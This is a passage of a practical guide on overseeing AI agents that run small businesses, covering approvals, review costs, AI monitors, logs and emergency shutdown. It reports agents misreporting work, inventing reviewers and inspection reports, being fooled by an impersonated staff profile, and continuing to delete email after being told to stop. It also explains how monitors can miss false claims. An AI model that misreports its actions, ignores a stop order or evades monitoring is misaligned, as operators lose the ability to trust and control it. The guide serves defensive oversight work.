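Applied strictly, this rule would require a person to approve every email, because nobody can recall an email once it is sent. The operator therefore needs standing approvals for routine actions. A person approves a type of action once, and software lets the agent repeat it within fixed limits on content, number and amount. A standing approval should expire after about a month so that someone reviews it again.

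The table applies the rule to a small poster shop with a threshold of $200.

| Action | Can the business undo it? | Possible cost | Affects outsiders? | New kind of business? | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change a $40 price by up to 10% | Yes, for future orders | $200 on 50 orders | Slightly | No | Agent |
| Answer a question from approved facts | No | Small | Yes | No | Agent, under a standing approval |
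| Pay a $40 refund that the policy allows | No | $40 | Yes, in their favor | No | Agent, under a standing approval |
| Reorder mailing tubes from the usual supplier | Perhaps | $180 | Yes | No | Agent, under a standing approval |
| Email an offer to 500 strangers | No | Refunds and fines | Yes | No | Person |
| Sign a one-year software contract | No | $360 | Yes | No | Person |
| Hire a part-time worker | With difficulty | About $2,000 a month | Yes | No | Person |
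| Dismiss a worker | With difficulty | A legal claim | Yes | No | Person |
| Borrow $5,000 | Only by repaying it | $5,000 plus interest | Yes | No | Person |
| Start charging to place people in jobs | Partly | Refunds and fines | Yes | Yes | Person, after a legal check |

Most of the shop's daily actions fall in the first four rows, while hiring or borrowing may come up a few times a year. The limits matter as much as the kind of action. If the agent cut the $40 price by half, the discount would cost the shop $1,000 over 50 sales, so a person would have to approve it. The agent could stay under the threshold by splitting a $500 supply order into three, so software should add up the week's orders to each supplier.

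The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, recommends human approval for high-stakes and irreversible actions. It also recommends approval for unusual behavior, which the rule above would miss. If the shop normally orders 100 tubes and the agent tries to order 15 small batches from 15 different suppliers, a person should look at the pattern even though each order is cheap.

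The framework includes an example from Dayos, a company that automates office software. Dayos scored each type of IT support request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles about 60% of requests alone and needs an engineer's approval for another 30%. It doesn't handle the riskiest 10%, such as security changes. A business run by an agent should also forbid some actions entirely, because an approver will sometimes approve one by mistake. For example, an agent never needs to delete its own logs, so the operator can withhold that access.

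### Dismissals under California law

From 1 July 2027, employers in California won't be able to rely solely on an automated system to dismiss or discipline an employee, according to National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the act, SB 947, on 30 September 2026. If an employer relies *primarily* on such a system, a person must corroborate the result using the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews. The employer can't use a result that the reviewer finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

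Suppose a shop's agent recommends dismissing a clerk for ten late arrivals. A reviewer who compares the agent's list with the work schedule might discover that the clerk had swapped shifts on three of those days. A manager who just clicks "approve" hasn't corroborated the recommendation. But the law doesn't define "primarily relies", so an employer and a dismissed worker may disagree about whether the law required the check.

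The employer must also tell the worker in writing that it relied primarily on the system, that a person corroborated the result, and whom to contact. According to ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’*, the state's labor commissioner, attorney general and local prosecutors will enforce the law. Before the governor signed it, Senator Jerry McNerney's office described it as potentially the first such law in the US in *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight*.

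SB 947 is narrower than a bill Newsom vetoed in 2025. That bill would also have covered hiring and independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. So an agent could drop a freelance designer without triggering SB 947. The operator should still require a person's approval for hiring and for ending a freelancer's contract, since discrimination and contract law may apply.

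### The cost of review

Suppose an agent takes 400 actions a day that reach someone outside the business, such as messages and payments. A person who spends one minute on each needs 6.7 hours to review them all. If software flags 5% of them as risky and the person reads only those 20, the review takes 20 minutes.

The shorter review misses some harmful actions. If 1% of the actions are harmful, that is four a day. If the flag catches three-quarters of them, one still gets through every day, or about 30 a month.

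Whether full review is worth paying for depends on how much harm the actions missed by the flag would do. At $25 an hour, reviewing everything for 30 days costs $5,000, while reviewing only the flagged actions costs $250. If full review catches every harmful action, the extra $4,750 prevents 30 that the flag would miss, at about $158 each. A clumsy reply to a customer usually costs less than that, but a loan the business can't repay costs far more. A person should approve every action of a kind where mistakes are expensive, and the operator can use the flag for the rest.

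Some operators will object that reviewing an agent's work defeats the purpose of delegating it. A person who spends 6.7 hours a day reading an agent's output has close to a full-time job, and the $5,000 would exceed Andon Market's sales of about $4,000 a month. An agent that needs approval overnight also has to wait until someone is awake to give it. IMDA itself accepts that overseeing everything continuously becomes impractical at scale.

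Reviewing every action defeats the purpose of using an agent only if the operator wanted to do no work, or if the business earns too little to pay a reviewer. The small shops that business platforms advertise may often be in that position, which is a reason to give their agents fewer risky actions to take. For other operators, full review still saves most of the work. If a person would need ten minutes to do each action, 400 actions would take 67 hours, and reviewing them at one minute each would save 90% of that time.

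### Whether people read what they approve

A reviewer may stop reading carefully after the agent has been right many times. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) calls this automation bias, the tendency to over-trust an automated system that has been reliable. IMDA warns about it but doesn't measure how often people approve agents' actions without reading them.

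Older research on other systems supports the warning. In a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, people flew a simulated aircraft, some with a computer aid that was usually right. Those with the aid missed problems it failed to mention and followed its wrong advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of the safety alerts in drug-prescribing software. Many of those alerts were irrelevant, so the doctors were often right to ignore them, but a person who dismisses alerts all day can easily dismiss an important one.

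The same could happen with the 20 flagged actions, because 17 of them are harmless. A reviewer who approves everything will be right 85% of the time. If the reviewer rejects only 80% of the harmful actions they see, 1.6 harmful actions will get through each day instead of 1.

IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an action and how long they take. A low rejection rate may mean that reviewers aren't reading the requests or that the agent is doing well. In this example, a careful reviewer should reject about 15% of the flagged actions, so one who rejects 2% probably isn't reading them. The operator can test this more directly by planting a few bad requests, such as an invoice for someone who never placed an order. The software must block these even if the reviewer approves them.

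Clear approval requests make careful review easier. IMDA recommends short requests that state the risk, and a written justification for high-risk decisions. Tencent's coding assistant, an example in IMDA's framework, explains complicated commands in plain language before the user approves them. For a business, the request should show who gets the money, how much the business is committing in total, and whether it can undo the commitment. These details should come from the payment system or the contract, because the agent's description could be wrong.

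### Supervision at HurumoAI

Supervising agents can create a lot of work, as it did at HurumoAI. Evan Ratliff started the company in June 2025 with five AI agents, two as co-founders and three as employees. In Scientific American's *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up*, he describes agents phoning him unprompted to report work they had never done. About 10% of their statements were invented, and because he couldn't tell which, he had to check them all. If agents send 20 reports a day and each has a 10% chance of being false, there is an 88% chance that at least one is false. Rock-Torcivia reports that this constant checking added to Ratliff's workload as the only human executive.

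The agents usually stopped working on a task unless he prompted them, but they could also be hard to stop. After he joked about a company offsite, the agents exchanged more than 150 messages about venues and dates in two hours, using up $30 of credit before he shut them down. The agent in charge of human resources once sent the company's intern 11 Slack messages in a minute. A limit on messages per hour would have worked better than having a person approve these messages one at a time, since each was harmless and the person might have passed them all.

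Ratliff found some parts of the job easier than managing people because the agents had no personal problems. When he gave them a highly structured environment, they built a working prototype within three months. Narrow tasks with testable results probably saved him more checking than better reports would have.

### Andon Labs' vending machines

Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) covers seven real vending machines that agents ran in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. By August 2025 the agents had used six models, served more than 500 people and sold over $14,000 of goods. None had made a meaningful profit, although the lab's staff regularly intervened.

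One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, held a "happy hour" in which everything cost $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck that a customer asked for. It also sold another customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. When someone asked whether the promotion was financially viable, the agent estimated its costs at $493,345 against $40 of revenue. It asked Andon Labs for guidance and then cancelled orders. Requiring approval based on the total commitment would have stopped these sales, whereas a spending limit would not have, because money was coming in. The orders might have been harder to cancel in a shop with ordinary customers.

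Human review did stop two other mistakes. A customer who pretended to have $1 million asked an agent to find new language-processing algorithms, and it drafted an email to MIT about licensing some. The email failed review and wasn't sent. In the other case, people copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each, but a person still had to make the purchase, and nobody did. The agent could see only users' names, so it couldn't tell the copy from the real employee. An operator should therefore accept approvals only through a secure login, not through chat messages. The lab doesn't report how many bad actions its reviewers missed, so these cases show only that review can work.

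Some agents made false claims about their controls. One running on GPT-5 claimed to use a script that filled an Amazon cart and left the final click to a person, but it had no such script. Another, running on a smaller OpenAI model, claimed that a pricing team reviewed every price change, and when asked for names it made up four. It also invented a safety inspection report. Operators therefore have to test whether a control works rather than ask the agent, for example by telling it to make a payment that should need approval.

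The operator also must plan for times when no approver is available. When Andon Labs' staff didn't respond to refund requests for a while, the agent acting as chief executive wrote repeatedly about a "payment apocalypse" and created many useless tasks. IMDA recommends denying an action by default when nobody can approve it. That is the safe choice for the payment, but the customer still needs an answer. The software should send the customer a standard reply, pause the task to avoid running up inference costs, and contact a second approver.

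### A second AI as supervisor

Andon Labs' staff could read nearly every customer conversation but not everything the agents wrote, so the lab had other models monitor the agents. To keep costs down, these supervisors read short, overlapping sections of the agents' messages as they appeared. They could spot obvious harm but often saw too little context to tell whether a statement was true. Checking "your order has shipped", for example, requires the shipping record. The lab therefore also had a reasoning model examine much longer sections afterward. The lab doesn't report how much misconduct either method caught.

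A supervisor can share the agent's weaknesses, as Seymour Cash did in Project Vend. In the earlier example, the flag misses one harmful action a day. A second check that also misses a quarter of harmful actions would reduce this to one every four days if its mistakes were independent of the flag's, but it would make no difference if it missed the same actions. A model from a different developer may make different mistakes, but ordinary software that compares messages with payment and delivery records is more reliable for anything those records can confirm or disprove.

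The supervisor should be able to hold an action but not approve one that the operator has reserved for a person. It shouldn't have a revenue goal, because that would give it the same incentive as the agent to overlook a false claim. It also doesn't need to chat with the agent. Andon Labs found that its agents were more long-winded and less professional with each other than with customers.

The agent shouldn't get unlimited attempts either, or it could keep rewording a false claim until the supervisor missed it. Cyber Sierra, another company in the Singapore framework, has an agent that fills in security questionnaires. If the agent's answer hasn't passed two automated checks within three tries, the software stops it from trying again.

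A supervisor can also read the agent's reasoning, but IMDA warns that the reasoning may not faithfully explain what the agent did. Andon Labs gave its agents a notebook, told them that nobody else could read it, and monitored what they wrote. This may work less well on newer models, which may have learned about the method in training because the lab has published it.

### Records and signs of trouble

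The operator needs records complete enough to reconstruct what happened without asking the agent. For each outward action, software should save the time, the recipient, the exact text or amount, and the information the agent had. It should also record which model and instructions were in use, because a change in either can explain a sudden change in the agent's behavior. For approvals, it should save who approved the action, what they saw, and how long they took. Delaware's draft bill would go further by requiring a signed record of every action.

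The agent's software can add entries to the log, but the agent must not be able to change or delete them. The log should include the actions that software blocked, since an agent that has tried the same forbidden payment 12 times is a concern even if it never succeeded.

The operator should judge the business mainly by figures the agent cannot alter. The bank has the balance, the payment processor has the sales and refunds, the email provider has the number of messages, and the developer or platform has the inference bill. The operator should look these up with a separate login. Customers also need a complaints address that goes straight to a person, because an agent that controls the only inbox can delete their messages.

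| Sign | Where it appears | Possible cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent reports more sales than customers paid for | Payment processor | Invented sales |
| Messages or inference costs double in a day | Email and model accounts | A loop or a spam campaign |
| The agent keeps attempting a blocked action | Access log | An attempt to get around a limit |
| A new account that nobody approved | Verification emails | A hidden subscription or an attempt to avoid a ban |
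| Complaints stop while card disputes rise | Inbox and payment processor | Deleted complaints |
| A reviewer approves everything within seconds | Approval log | Nobody is reading |

The operator should plan a response to each sign. Unexplained growth in inference costs can wait for the daily review if a cap limits the bill, but the software should pause the agent immediately after a suspicious payment or a burst of messages. None of these signs proves that the agent is misbehaving. Messages may double because a product has sold well, which the operator can check against the payments.

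### Stopping the agent

The operator can switch off the agent, the platform can suspend the account, and the developer can cut off access to the model. A bank or payment processor can stop payments. Each controls only part of the business, and perhaps only the operator knows all the parts. The operator should therefore name a second person who can stop everything, and give that person working logins and permission to act without asking.

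An operator should be able to stop the agent even if it ignores an order to stop. Summer Yue's AI assistant kept deleting her email after she told it to stop. Andon Labs had seen no agent refuse a shutdown by August 2025, but its experience covered only six models, all now old.

In an emergency, the operator can revoke access in this order:

1. Use the platform's stop control and revoke the key that lets the agent call the model. Without a model, the agent can't make new decisions.
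2. Freeze the cards and block transfers from the bank. If the agent holds the private key to a cryptocurrency wallet, move the money out, because changing a password won't disable that key.
3. Close the checkout, pause the adverts and cancel scheduled emails. All of these can continue after the agent has stopped.
4. Take back the email account, end its open sessions and delete its access tokens, since some of them may still work after a password change. Whoever controls this account can reset the passwords of many others.
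5. Revoke access to suppliers, social media and website hosting, but leave the website and the records in place.

If an attacker has stolen the agent's credentials, stopping the model won't stop the attacker. The operator should then secure the money first and the email account next.

In the earlier pre-order example, the agent used $50 of inference and took $1,200 of orders each hour. Delaying the shutdown by 20 minutes to look for a password would therefore add about $417 to the possible loss. Before launch, the operator should practise the shutdown with a timer and a test order, and check that the agent can't send or buy anything afterward.

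An agent is much easier to stop if it has its own credentials, because the operator can remove its access without locking out the staff. IMDA recommends giving each agent its own identity, linking it to a responsible person or department, and keeping a central list of agents. Permissions can also expire every 24 hours unless a person renews them, so that the agent stops by itself if the operator falls ill or forgets about the business.

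Someone must still be able to run the business when the agent is stopped. IMDA warns that people who leave a process to an agent may forget how to do it by hand. A page of instructions for filling orders and paying refunds would help the operator keep serving customers while investigating the problem.

### What remains after the agent stops

A stopped agent can leave behind debts that its bank balance doesn't show. Suppose the poster shop has $2,000 across all its accounts when the operator stops the agent.

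| What the business owes | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Refunds for 25 unfilled orders at $40 | $1,000 |
| Supplier bills | $600 |
| Adverts that have run but not yet been billed | $500 |
| Sales tax | $300 |
| A last month of eight subscriptions at $30 | $240 |
| Total | $2,640 |

The business is $640 short. If it can make and post each poster for $15, it can fill the orders for $375 and reduce the gap to $15. If ten recent customers then return goods worth $400, the gap grows to $415. An operator who wants to close the business should therefore consider finishing its orders before paying refunds, as long as the products are safe and the delivery dates are still possible.

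The operator should search the agent's email for subscriptions and free trials that aren't on the list, then cancel each one with the seller and save the confirmation.

The business needs to keep enough money for later refunds and card disputes, along with an inbox that a person reads. It should also keep its domain name registered for at least a year. If the name lapses, a stranger can register it, receive customers' emails and perhaps reset the passwords of old accounts.

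Personal data may remain in the customer database, the agent's memory, the message logs, and any lists of sales leads. European law doesn't let a business keep such data longer than it needs to, but tax law may require it to keep order records for several years. The operator should first export the necessary records from the platform, then delete the other copies and ask the platform to do the same. If the operator might send marketing emails again, they should keep the list of people who opted out.

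The business still owes wages, loan payments and supplier bills after the agent stops. If the business is a company, the owner shouldn't take out the remaining cash before paying creditors, who may be able to recover the money. Someone has to tell lenders, suppliers and workers that the agent no longer acts for the business. Otherwise, a supplier might fill an order that the agent placed just before it stopped.

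### What official guidance asks of an operator

The official documents from 2026 differ greatly in how much they ask of an operator.

| Document | Status | What it asks of an operator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore's framework, IMDA | Voluntary | Approval for high-stakes, irreversible and unusual actions, checks on approvers, secure logs, and a way to take the agent offline |
| California's SB 947 | Binding from 1 July 2027 | A person's check before an employer acts mainly on an AI's recommendation to dismiss or discipline an employee, and a written notice |
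| US agent standards initiative, NIST | Standards work, launched in early 2026 | No duties at launch |

Singapore's framework is the most useful of these for an operator choosing controls. The government launched it in January, and IMDA updated it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, compliance is voluntary, but organizations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

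The framework suits a large company better than a person running one shop. It divides responsibility among senior managers, product teams, security staff and users. A sole operator has all four jobs, so nobody else checks whether they read what they approve. Two operators could partly solve this by reviewing a sample of each other's approvals every month. The framework also sets no figures for an acceptable rejection rate or response time. Its examples come from companies describing their own systems, mostly for internal work such as coding, IT support and payroll, so they are weak evidence for an agent that constantly deals with strangers.

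The framework is stricter about OpenClaw, the assistant that deleted Yue's email. IMDA advises against using an unmodified copy in systems that handle financial transactions, and against leaving it unsupervised for long periods. IMDA also recommends enforcing approvals in the surrounding software, because an agent may bypass or forget an instruction in its prompt. An operator who connects an unmodified copy to a bank account and leaves it to make money would be going against this advice.

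The US work may eventually produce more detailed standards. NIST, the US standards agency, wants agents to work securely on behalf of their users and across different systems (*Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*). It plans to support industry standards, shared open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). The agency asked for comments on agent security by 9 March and on a paper about agent identity by 2 April, the law firm Pillsbury reports.

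Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI* mentions publications on agents by data-protection regulators in France, the UK and Spain. An operator with customers in those countries should read them before giving an agent access to personal data. Pillsbury expects practical standards to influence purchasing requirements and regulators' supervision of financial institutions. If banks have to meet those standards, a small shop may first encounter them as a condition of opening an account for its agent.
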